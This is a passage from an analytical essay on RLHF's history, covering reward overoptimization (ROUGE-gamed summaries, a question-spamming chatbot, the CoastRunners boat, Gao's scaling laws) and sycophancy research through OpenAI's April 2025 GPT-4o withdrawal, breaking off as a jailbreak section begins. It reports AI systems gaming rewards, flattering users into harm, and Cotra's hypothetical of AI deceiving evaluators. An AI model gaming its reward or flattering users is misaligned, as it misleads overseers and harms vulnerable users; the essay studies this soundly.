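ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, and ROUGE-L looks for the longest sequence of words that two summaries share in the same order. The version that scored best on both was by far the hardest to read. Its summary of a story about the racing driver Jenson Button scored 50 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.58 for the imitation version, but broke down towards the end into stray words such as "In" and "And" with full stops between them. When the team also tried ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of words, as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

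Paulus and colleagues had warned earlier in the paper that a system can game a metric of this kind without becoming more readable, and they had designed the mixed objective to prevent it. The imitation part rewards the model for producing words that a human writer would be likely to use next, so strings of fragments score poorly. The mixed version got the best ratings for both readability and relevance.

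Their abstract is still a little misleading. It presents the ROUGE-1 score of 41.16 as an advance on earlier systems and adds that human evaluation showed higher-quality summaries, but the score came from the version that people found least readable, and the good ratings went to the mixed version. The team had just demonstrated the fault in ROUGE, but still had reason to lead with its best ROUGE score because other researchers used ROUGE to rank summarisers.

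YouTube had a similar problem when it ranked videos by clicks. In a 2016 paper on its recommendation system, Paul Covington, Jay Adams and Emre Sargin of Google explained that ranking by clicks tends to promote deceptive videos that viewers don't finish. They considered viewing time a better measure, and YouTube had already switched to it in 2012. The company had a commercial reason to switch, without any theory of AI risk, because viewers who feel cheated by a thumbnail may leave, which reduces advertising revenue. Watch time is also an imperfect measure of quality, since a long video can score well without being good.

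### A chatbot that kept asking questions

Training on ROUGE or BLEU differs from RLHF because the reward doesn't depend on anyone's reactions. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), working mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came closer to RLHF in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. They let people chat with more than 40 dialogue models and collected 14,232 pairs of a user's message and a model's reply. They computed rewards from signs that people were enjoying themselves, including cheerful language, long conversations and laughter (measured by counting each "ha").

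They also rewarded the chatbot for asking questions, because good listeners ask them, and acknowledged that it could easily exploit this reward without any help from the user. A chatbot trained with an ordinary form of reinforcement learning did so. It asked a question in every turn and always used the maximum number of words and word-pieces, in sentences that made little sense. When a user asked what was up, it began its reply with "where did you get??".

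Jaques and colleagues dealt with this by adding a KL penalty. On a seven-point scale, average fluency rose from 2.36 without the penalty to 3.73 in one version with it, and quality rose from 1.87 to 2.33. The chatbots were still poor, and although the trained ones drew more positive reactions from users than the starting model did, their quality ratings were no better. The team thought its rewards probably didn't cover everything that makes a good conversation.

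They added the penalty only partly to prevent exploitation of the reward. They were also training on a fixed collection of old conversations, so the chatbot could not try out new replies to see how people would react. In that situation the learning method overestimates the value of replies it has hardly any data on, and so favours them. The penalty keeps the chatbot close to the starting model, whose replies resemble the data.

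Some of the same researchers had used a KL constraint in 2017 to train a model that writes music, using rewards based on music theory. OpenAI's 2019 project took the idea from them and credited both papers. Jaques and colleagues had read Christiano's Atari work by 2019, but they cited it as an example of asking people to press buttons, which they thought would not scale. So OpenAI's safety researchers got the KL constraint, the usual protection against overoptimization, from people who were trying to make better music and more agreeable chatbots. The history of RLHF is usually complicated by influence in the other direction, from safety researchers to other developers.

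### What OpenAI's safety researchers saw

OpenAI's best-known early example came in December 2016, when Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent they had trained to maximise points in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players are supposed to finish the course quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the way. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but it still scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average.

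This finding adds little to what Salesforce learned from its summariser. The designers chose a number that usually goes along with what they wanted, but after training it no longer did. Clark and Amodei treated it as a general warning that it is hard to specify what an AI system should do, and they suggested having people judge the system's behaviour as one remedy. Amodei then worked on the 2017 Atari paper, which used that remedy.

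A reward based on human judgement also had weaknesses. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, reported that their summarisers copied whole sentences 71 per cent of the time on Reddit posts and 98 per cent of the time on news articles. The raters chose the copied summaries over human-written ones for 96 per cent of the Reddit posts and 84 per cent of the news articles, which the team called worrisome. A program that only copied the first three sentences of the text did even better with the raters.

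The team had told raters to penalise inaccuracy and repetition but not copying, which is the easiest way to be accurate. When the researchers checked summaries themselves, the copying model was accurate on 26 of 30 Reddit posts and 29 of 30 news articles, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained by imitation. They also suspected that some raters were looking for copied sentences as a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate. The reward model had learned the raters' standard well enough, but that standard wasn't what the researchers wanted, so a more accurate reward model would not have helped.

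In their next project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon and colleagues, 2020), OpenAI's researchers deliberately overtrained some of their summarisers. They weakened the KL penalty from one summariser to the next and asked people to compare each one's summaries with those written by Reddit users. Light training improved the summaries, but with heavier training people liked them less and less, contrary to the reward model's predictions. At the heaviest training, people tended to prefer the summaries that the reward model scored lower.

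Stiennon and colleagues also tested ROUGE, using a simpler procedure called best-of-n sampling. A model writes n answers to the same request, a scoring method ranks them, and only the top one is kept. A larger n means stronger optimization, with no further training of the model. Selecting by ROUGE stopped helping sooner than selecting by the reward model, and at a much lower level of quality. Stiennon and colleagues noted earlier findings that optimizing ROUGE does not reliably improve summaries. They evidently regarded this failure as closely related to the reward model's, and the comparison shows that a learned reward can be optimized further than a formula before it fails.

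In practice, though, a team can retrain a reward model on bad outputs it scored too highly, whereas ROUGE will keep making the same mistakes. The learned reward model, for example, was biased toward longer summaries. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the edited version 76.4 per cent of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6 per cent of the time.

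### A reward model in place of people

Stiennon and colleagues had found a curve for one task and one early version of their reward model. Finding out how the curve changes with model size or the amount of data would have required thousands more human judgements for every point. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) wrote that researchers had often observed the effect but had not measured it carefully because of this expense. Gao and colleagues avoided the expense by running their experiments without human judges.

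The researchers took a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth, calling it the gold reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the preferred one. They set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model's answers against a proxy and tracked how the gold model scored them. The proxy corresponds to the reward model in ordinary RLHF and the gold model to the human raters, except that the gold model can score as many answers as the researchers want, without the fatigue that affects people.

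The gold score rose and then fell, and a simple formula described its path. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the starting one. For best-of-n sampling, the gold reward was

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

and for reinforcement learning it was

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that the researchers fitted separately for each method. Roughly, $a$ describes how fast quality improves at the start and $b$ how strongly further optimization works against it.

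Suppose that for best-of-n sampling $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.25 (invented numbers). At $d = 1$ the reward is $1 \times (1 - 0.25) = 0.75$. At $d = 2$ it peaks at $2 \times (1 - 0.5) = 1.0$, and at $d = 3$ it falls back to $3 \times (1 - 0.75) = 0.75$. The KL divergence for best-of-n is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so it takes about 6 samples to reach $d = 1$, about 147 to reach $d = 2$ and about 22,000 to reach $d = 3$. A developer who generated 22,000 answers to every request would get the same quality as one who generated six.

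For reinforcement learning, the reward peaks where $\log d = a/b - 1$. If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.5, it peaks at about 1.36 when $d \approx 2.7$, and the whole gain is gone by $d \approx 7.4$. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that the formula can't be right for very small $d$, because it implies an infinite slope at $d = 0$. The other forms they had tried fitted worse.

It's easy to fit a curve to existing data, so the best evidence for the best-of-n law is that it held for new data. The team chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 samples before running an experiment with up to 60,000.

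Larger proxy reward models did better, and the constants changed smoothly with their size, so the researchers could predict the peak for a proxy of a given size. More comparisons also helped, though the improvement was less regular. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, whatever their size. The size of the language model being trained mattered little. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. The researchers had expected that a larger model might exploit the proxy sooner. They compared only two sizes, however, so the evidence is limited.

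Gao and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty made training settle closer to the starting model, but at any given distance the gold score was no better than without the penalty. Stopping training early would have had the same effect. They cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings, and they left the penalty out of their other experiments. If the result holds more widely, the KL penalty, which OpenAI had borrowed from Jaques, limits the damage but doesn't make the reward model any harder to exploit.

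They also tried to explain the two constants. A proxy contains random error, so optimization partly selects answers whose scores are too high by chance. They thought this made quality rise more slowly than the proxy predicted, which affects $a$, but it could not make quality fall in the simple cases they analysed. They attributed the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data, such as the needlessly long ones they had found in other experiments with InstructGPT's set-up.

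Because a model replaces the human raters, the experiment can only reveal the gap between a proxy and the gold model it learned from. If the raters are wrong about what they want, as Ziegler's were about copying, the gold model's scores include their mistakes, and those scores serve as the correct answers. Gao and colleagues called this the main limitation of the work, and cited a robotic hand from the 2017 project that had learned to look, to its human judges, as if it were grasping a ball.

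### What later researchers did with the laws

Other researchers adopted the gold-model design. Coste, Anwar and colleagues used it in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) and found that training against several reward models at once reduces the problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that the problem persists in newer methods that train directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. They used GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality, and Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted their results well. A quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-n law, fitted about equally well, so their data support the rise and fall in quality more than they support one exact formula.

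Gao and colleagues had left the effect of data without a clean law. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. In a simplified mathematical model, they proved that the improvement over the starting model can't exceed

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows ($d^2$ in Gao's notation), $M$ is the number of human comparisons, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true quality across possible answers, and $p$ is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given request. The first term in the brackets limits how much the model can gain by changing, and the second limits how much anyone can learn from the comparisons. Once $K$ exceeds the second term, increasing $K$ no longer raises the ceiling.

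For example, if $p$ were 0.01, 100,000 comparisons would support a KL divergence of about 7.6, and a million would support about 9.9, so ten times as much data allows only slightly more optimization. Since $\sqrt{K}$ is the same as $d$, the formula also explains the steady early rise in Gao's curves. But it gives only a ceiling, which can explain why gains stop but not why quality then falls.

To test the part about data, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score achievable with each proxy grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 per cent of the variation and plain $\log M$ explained 99.0 per cent. With noisy labels, $\log M$ fit very slightly better. The square root's advantage was clearer for the larger proxies.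 The results therefore extend the 2022 laws without overturning them. The team did not use human preferences or train a language model against the proxies, so whether the new law holds in a real RLHF run is still an open question.

### Would a product team have drawn the curves?

Product researchers discovered without needing safety researchers that a score can rise while quality stays flat or falls. By 2017 they had published this finding, along with working remedies. This fits the conjecture that developers catch a failure when they measure it, it harms them and they can tell it from ordinary error. The finding and the remedies depended on Google and Salesforce paying people to read the output. A team that reported only BLEU or ROUGE would have seen only progress, and we can't tell from published papers how many such teams there were.

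Google and Salesforce did not need the curves, because each could make its decision from a single comparison. Google dropped reinforcement learning from its production experiments, and Salesforce added imitation to its objective. Neither published a study of how quality changed as optimization increased, or of whether a better reward would have postponed the decline.

Developers had a good commercial reason to want Gao's results. Human comparisons and training are expensive, and the results bear on how large a reward model to build and when to stop optimizing. The paper also suggested, under simplifying assumptions, how much a developer might gain by pausing to collect fresh comparisons and retrain the reward model. Developers already used scaling laws to plan the far more expensive first stage of training, so fitting such curves was a familiar idea. John Schulman was one of the paper's three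 authors, and if Christiano was right about Schulman's motives, at least one person with a product developer's interests wanted these curves.

However, a developer can find the peak without a scaling law. It can save copies of the model during training, show their answers to raters and release the copy they like best. It would need a check like this anyway, because a peak measured with a gold model doesn't show where the peak is for real people. Much of the range that Gao and colleagues studied is also well beyond what any sensible product would use. No developer would generate 60,000 answers to a customer's question to keep only one. The far end of the curve matters mainly to people who expect future systems to optimize much harder than today's. Gao and colleagues gave that as a reason for the work, writing that models of the effect could be critical for avoiding dangerous misalignment.

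The slow progress on data also suggests that commercial demand was weak. For a product team, the most useful question here is probably how far to optimize given the comparisons it has paid for. Gao and colleagues did not find a clean answer in 2022. Aouad and colleagues offered one in 2026, but they were working at a university and presented it as alignment research. Companies may have worked out their own answers and kept them private. No developer seems to have published an account of using the 2022 scaling laws to tune a product, but a company would have little reason to publish one.

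Some of the mathematics might have come from outside safety research. Aouad and colleagues trace the square-root relationship to a 2016 paper by Daniel Russo and James Zou on a general statistical problem, the bias that comes from analysing data and then reporting whatever looks best. A statistician interested in reward models could have made the connection.

A product team doing RLHF would probably have found within months of starting that quality rises and then falls, provided it kept asking people about the results. A public law relating this pattern to model size and data might have taken several more years, and might never have appeared if each company had only looked for its own peak. The delay would have mattered fairly little to product developers, but more to anyone trying to judge in advance whether stronger models make overoptimization worse, since testing saved copies of one model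 doesn't show how the next will behave.

Ziegler's copying summarisers are harder to fit into this account. Their reward was high and raters scored them highly, so a product team that trusted its ratings would have reported a success. The team might have hesitated over the ROUGE scores, which were lower for the copying models than for the models trained by imitation. OpenAI's researchers noticed the problem because they read the summaries themselves and asked why people preferred them to human-written ones.

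## Sycophancy: from laboratory finding to the GPT-4o withdrawal

Good ratings can hide sycophancy, just as they hid the fault in OpenAI's copying summarisers. When a chatbot agrees with a user's false belief, the user may well click the thumbs-up, and a company that counts those clicks will record a success.

### How a slight preference becomes a habit

The usual explanation is that raters somewhat prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model learns to score those answers higher, and training then makes them more common. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. Under the training objective in the first section, the ideal trained model gives each answer the probability

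$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees with it 30 per cent of the time (all the numbers here are invented). Raters shown an agreeing answer and a correction pick the agreeing one 52.5 per cent of the time, a preference too small for anyone reading through their choices to notice. A reward model that captures this preference exactly will score agreement 0.1 points higher, since $\sigma(0.1)$ is 0.525. With $\beta$ at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreement over correction by $e^{0.1/0.1}$, or about 2.7, so the trained model agrees 54 per cent of the time. Halving $\beta$ raises this to 76 per cent.

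The example gives every agreeing answer the same score, but real scores vary. Shapira and colleagues show that a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can increase sycophancy under strong optimization, even when corrections score higher on average. They also show that the effect depends on the starting model's behaviour. If that model agreed only 1 per cent of the time, the same training would raise the rate to less than 3 per cent.

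One proposed fix is to subtract a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its starting level. A developer using this method would still need a way to tell when users are wrong.

### From a thought experiment to five chatbots

In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) described the danger more than a year before ChatGPT's release. She imagined an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. Some candidates are "Sycophants", who will do whatever makes the child happy in the short term, and the child has no good way to tell them from honest candidates. Cotra argued that training on human evaluations could produce a model that behaves like a Sycophant. For example, an AI financial adviser trained on customers' approval might put their money into Ponzi schemes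 because the returns look wonderful.

Cotra had no experiments, and she was writing about powerful future systems that might lie and tamper with cameras to keep their evaluators happy. A chatbot that praises bad poetry is a much smaller problem, but the incentive to please evaluators is the same.

Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic tested for sycophancy in December 2022. They used language models to write large numbers of test questions, including some in which a user describes their background and opinions and then asks a multiple-choice question about politics, philosophy or language-processing research. A sycophantic model picks the answer that matches the user's opinions. Anthropic's larger models, up to 52 billion parameters, did this more than smaller ones. RLHF did not reduce the tendency and sometimes made it worse.

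Google's first paper on the subject, *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, followed in August 2023. Wei, Huang and colleagues took the problem and their first three tests from Perez's paper, and also cited Cotra, so this was not an independent discovery. They found the same pattern in Google's PaLM models, which became more sycophantic without any RLHF. Scaling from 8 to 62 billion parameters increased sycophancy by 19.8 per cent, and scaling to 540 billion added another 10 per cent. Instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning on many written tasks, made the smallest model repeat the user's opinion 26 per cent more often.

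Perez's questions had no correct answers, so Wei and colleagues added 2,500 false sums. All but the smallest of the tuned models disagreed almost every time when asked whether 1 + 1 = 956446. But the models tended to agree when the user claimed to be a mathematics professor who believed the sum was correct. This comparison distinguishes deference to the user from an inability to do the arithmetic.

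The team also tried a remedy that needed little extra training. They wrote examples in which a user's opinion had no bearing on whether a claim was true, and removed those with claims the model couldn't judge correctly on its own. Training on the remaining examples took about 20 minutes on 64 chips for the smallest model and six hours on 512 chips for the largest. Agreement on Perez's questions fell by between 4.7 and 10 per cent. The larger models stopped endorsing false sums, but the smallest began to endorse all of them.

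Wei and colleagues mention in a footnote that ChatGPT and Bard had shown no significant sycophancy in preliminary tests. Academics at Ohio State University had already found that ChatGPT gave way to users on a different kind of test, but a product team that ran Wei's check in 2023 could reasonably have concluded that it had nothing to fix.

Wang, Yue and Sun (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?*, asked whether language models reason or only reproduce familiar patterns. They chose problems ChatGPT had solved correctly, then had a second copy of ChatGPT play a user who believed a wrong solution. After two rounds of argument, ChatGPT had accepted a wrong answer in 22 per cent to more than 70 per cent of cases, depending on the type of problem. On school mathematics the figure was 41.6 per cent. It was still 35.1 per cent for problems ChatGPT had solved correctly in all nine repeated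 attempts, so uncertainty can't explain most of the failures. In half of the 30 mathematics failures the researchers read closely, ChatGPT had simply apologised and adopted the user's mistake.

This is the closest case to an independent discovery. Wang and colleagues came to it through an interest in reasoning, and ran their experiments in April and May 2023, about five months after Perez's paper. They cite Perez in a passage that also cites Wei's paper from August, so they wrote at least part of that passage after the experiments. We can't tell whether they had read Perez when they designed the test. But anyone who argued with ChatGPT about arithmetic could have noticed the problem, and I think product teams would have found it within a year or so, because a chatbot that abandons correct answers is plainly less useful.

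Two months after Google's paper, Anthropic published the most thorough study of the period, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The study tested two versions of Claude, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2 on tasks closer to ordinary use. All five gave more positive feedback on a poem or an argument when the user said they liked it or had written it. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. Llama 2's accuracy fell by as much as 27 per cent when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

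Sharma and colleagues then looked for the cause in Anthropic's training data. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs, and fitted a statistical model to predict which answer people had chosen. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement was consistently one of the best predictors, though not always the best, and truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen. This supports the first step of the usual explanation, that people prefer answers that agree with them, but the preference is modest.

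They also wrote replies to 266 popular misconceptions and scored them with the reward model behind Claude 2, which was trained on a mixture of human and AI judgements. The model scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a correction without an explanation 95 per cent of the time. A correction with an explanation usually beat the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45 per cent of the time. Human raters also usually preferred the explained correction, but they became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The raters had not taken part in the conversations, so the experiment tested whether people can spot a convincing falsehood, not whether they enjoy hearing their own beliefs confirmed. The sycophantic replies were also unusually strong, because the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 attempts.

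Using this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, and during that training it gave more biased feedback and more often repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But when the researchers used the same reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, both repeating poem mistakes and giving in to a user's wrong answer became less common.

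### Is preference training really to blame?

That last observation received little attention until Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), academics at Yale and Duke, followed it up in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They studied three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training, and gave every copy three tests. The first tested whether the model would drop a correct answer after repeated objections, the second used Perez's opinion questions, and the third measured how far the model flattered people who asked for personal advice. The table shows the percentage of sycophantic answers after supervised fine-tuning and in the finished model.

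| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer | 53.4 → 42.6 | 60.5 → 67.9 | 50.9 → 45.7 |
| Matches the user's opinion | 91.8 → 91.7 | 79.6 → 93.5 | 84.8 → 93.5 |
| Flatters in personal advice | 76.6 → 74.5 | 83.9 → 86.8 | 74.5 → 74.0 |

The rates are high everywhere, and most of the sycophancy was there before preference training started. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. OLMo's large increase on opinion questions came mostly from a later stage, reinforcement learning with checkable answers.

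These results don't rule out a role for preference training. Developers often use existing chatbots to write the example answers for supervised fine-tuning, and a chatbot that learned flattery from raters can pass it on through those examples. The three models also learned from fixed sets of comparisons, not from the continuing approval of live users. Still, together with Google's results, they show that a developer can end up with a sycophantic model without doing RLHF. There would have been sycophantic chatbots to discover even if safety researchers had never promoted the method.

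The pressure to agree can also come from an AI judge. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta trained a small Llama model against one. They identified values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make the judge favour agreement. Scoring rules that emphasised these values produced about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than rules that played them down. When the values were chosen at random, emphasising them sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

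The theory and the measurements are compatible. Shapira's formula predicts more sycophancy when the reward favours agreement and less when it favours correction, so the effect depends on the particular reward a developer uses. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI changed a reward it was using.

### The April 2025 update

GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI released an update to it over 24 and 25 April, and users immediately complained about absurd flattery. The *New York Times* investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a user who mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" and was told the idea "has potential". The update also encouraged anger, doubts and impulsive decisions, and OpenAI acknowledged that this could be dangerous.

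Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. On Tuesday, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had put too much weight on short-term feedback. It published a longer account on Friday 2 May.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company called this an early assessment, and because it made several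 changes at once, outsiders cannot tell how much the ratings contributed.

The update generally did well in automated tests of its abilities and behaviour. In an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small share of users given the new version with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although its published rules for model behaviour explicitly discouraged it and its researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI released the update because the users who tried it had liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call".

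Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, report that by April the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success. Among the candidate updates, staff singled out one they called HH because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it the next day. OpenAI released HH even though the Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, thought it was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language.

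The two accounts disagree on an important point, whether OpenAI's staff had recognised the sycophancy before the release. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told the *Times* that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, apparently before the release. If the employees are right, the company had recognised the fault but gave more weight to its usage figures than to the people who saw it. If OpenAI's account is right, its testers had noticed something but had not recognised it as sycophancy.

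### Would users have exposed it anyway?

In this case, developers found the failure without needing safety researchers. People could see that a chatbot's praise for a soggy cereal café was ridiculous without reading Sharma's paper, and OpenAI decided to withdraw the update about two days after releasing it to everyone. A company with no safety researchers would have received the same complaints and mockery, and could also have gone back to its old version. On this evidence, developers would have learned by April 2025 at the latest that training on user approval produces flattery, about two years and four months after Perez's paper.

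But the users who complained were the most vocal, and they were reacting to a sudden change. HH replaced a late-March version called GG, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. OpenAI still went back to GG to keep its gains in mathematics, science and coding. GG then remained the default until August.

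The users on whom this milder flattery worked best had written to Altman in March about incredible conversations with a chatbot that, they said, understood them as no person ever had. The *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. Case reports can't show how much of this harm came from sycophancy, but they do suggest that the people most affected may be the least likely to report a fault. Users were good at exposing flattery clumsy enough to embarrass them, but not the kind they enjoyed.

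A product team relying on its usual measurements would have done no better, because the two that OpenAI trusted most, user preference and daily return, both supported releasing HH. A company can detect overoptimization by asking people about the output, but when OpenAI asked users about HH, they preferred it, and that preference was part of the problem. This fits the expectation that developers are slow to catch sycophancy while they measure success by approval.

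The GPT-4o episode doesn't clearly support either side, because OpenAI had safety research to draw on. By the time of the release, Cotra's warning was more than three years old, Anthropic's tests were public, and OpenAI's own rules identified sycophancy as a fault. None of this prevented the release, but I don't think that shows the research was worthless to product teams. OpenAI's post-mortem credits its primary reward with having restrained sycophancy until then, and we don't know how much the earlier research had shaped that reward. The research may have prevented a worse ChatGPT in 2023 or 2024, but we would have no record of that.

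### What the papers contributed to the repair

Safety research probably did little to speed up the withdrawal. Engineers had complaints and a previous version, which they could restore without knowing what had gone wrong. Diagnosis was also quick. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe teams gathering on Monday to examine what had gone into HH, and by Tuesday OpenAI had publicly named short-term feedback as the cause. The company already had a list of its changes, and thumbs-up data is an obvious possible cause when a chatbot becomes too eager to please. Sharma's finding that people partly reward agreement made the explanation easier to believe, but neither post-mortem credits a paper, and a competent team could have reached the same explanation without the finding in a few more days.

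The research could have helped more before the launch. The Model Behavior team had only an impression to set against the A/B test results, and OpenAI's managers went with the results. A sycophancy score that had jumped since the previous version would have been harder to dismiss. But the choice of test would have mattered. Google found little wrong with ChatGPT when it tried Perez's opinion questions in 2023. Sharma's feedback task checks whether a model praises a poem more when the user claims to have written it. This is much closer to what went wrong in April, and the task's code and data had been public for 18 months. Even a bad score might not have stopped the release, since OpenAI said it had used its tests of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block launches.

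After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch checks and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for holding back a release. According to the *Times*, work on such tests had already begun, and the company now sped it up. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August, was less validating and pushed back more against delusions. The earlier papers probably saved the most time during this slower repair, because a developer trying to reduce moderate flattery needs to measure it, and complaints are a poor measure. Without those papers, a team would have had to learn how to tell deference from ignorance and warmth from dishonesty, which had taken researchers several papers.

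### Do users want to be flattered?

Competition will eventually force companies to look for sycophancy if users dislike it, but if users like it, a company that removes it may lose customers to one that doesn't.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked at this in three collections of human choices between answers. Chatbot Arena collects votes from users of a public website. Anthropic's data comes from paid workers who chose as if they had written the requests, and Community Alignment comes from annotators in five countries. An AI grader, which matched human labels about 92 per cent of the time, rated how much each answer validated the user and whether the user's claim deserved validation. The researchers then took the share of comparisons in which people chose the more validating answer and subtracted the share in which they chose the less validating one.

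The preference for validation was weak overall, at 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. In all three, the two answers were most often equally validating. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a study by Cheng and colleagues that also found only a small preference for sycophantic answers, in four datasets. Much of the preference in their own data was also harmless, because people preferred agreement when they were right. But when Chatbot Arena users made an invalid claim about morality or their dealings with other people, the margin rose to 23.4 points, compared with 3.4 in Anthropic's data and minus 2.3 in Community Alignment. A person who has just described a quarrel with their sister wants to hear that they were in the right, while a paid annotator has no stake in it. This should worry product teams that train on live users' votes,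 as OpenAI did with its thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because those votes come from people judging answers about their own lives.

A user's vote on one answer may also differ from what that user wants over months. OpenAI said after the withdrawal that it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which assumes that users tire of flattery. The evidence for that assumption is weak. Users preferred HH to its rivals and were more likely to return to it daily, though an A/B test before a launch can't follow people for long. When GPT-5 arrived, some users complained that it was colder and that they had lost a friend.

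Users may like sycophancy even when it harms them. Yang and colleagues cite studies in which sycophantic chatbots misled beginners who were solving problems and made people less willing to act considerately towards others, more dependent on the chatbot, more overconfident, and more extreme in their attitudes. Counting thumbs-up ratings would not detect any of these effects, and some could even improve a company's figures, since dependent users return every day.

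Personalization could increase sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before the question and found that inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. OpenAI had also seen ChatGPT's memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. Companies add memory because customers find it useful, so a feature that helps sell their products may also make them more sycophantic.

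A company therefore has a clear reason to avoid flattery that makes it look foolish, and a much weaker one to look for flattery that people quietly enjoy. Safety researchers were two or three years ahead of the product teams on the first kind. I doubt product teams would have looked for the second kind until lawsuits or newspapers forced them to. In October 2025, after the withdrawal, the post-mortems and the first wrongful-death suit, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

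## Jailbreaks: failures that users went looking for

Users who get a chatbot to break its rules tend to post screenshots, whereas users who enjoy its flattery rarely report it. Some users try to get around refusals because they want the answer, and others because they see a refusal as a challenge or are annoyed that the model turned down a harmless request. They start trying once a developer releases a model trained to refuse, without anyone organising them, and the developer can hardly avoid hearing about what they find.

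A jailbreak is also easy to tell from an ordinary error. If a model refuses a request but then answers a reworded version, it was already able to answer the original.

Hostile users also make rare failures matter more. A product team might accept an accidental fault that occurs once in a thousand uses. But if one jailbreak attempt in a thousand works, someone who makes a thousand independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once ($1 - 0.999^{1000}$), and can then share the wording that worked.

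### Tay and other early warnings

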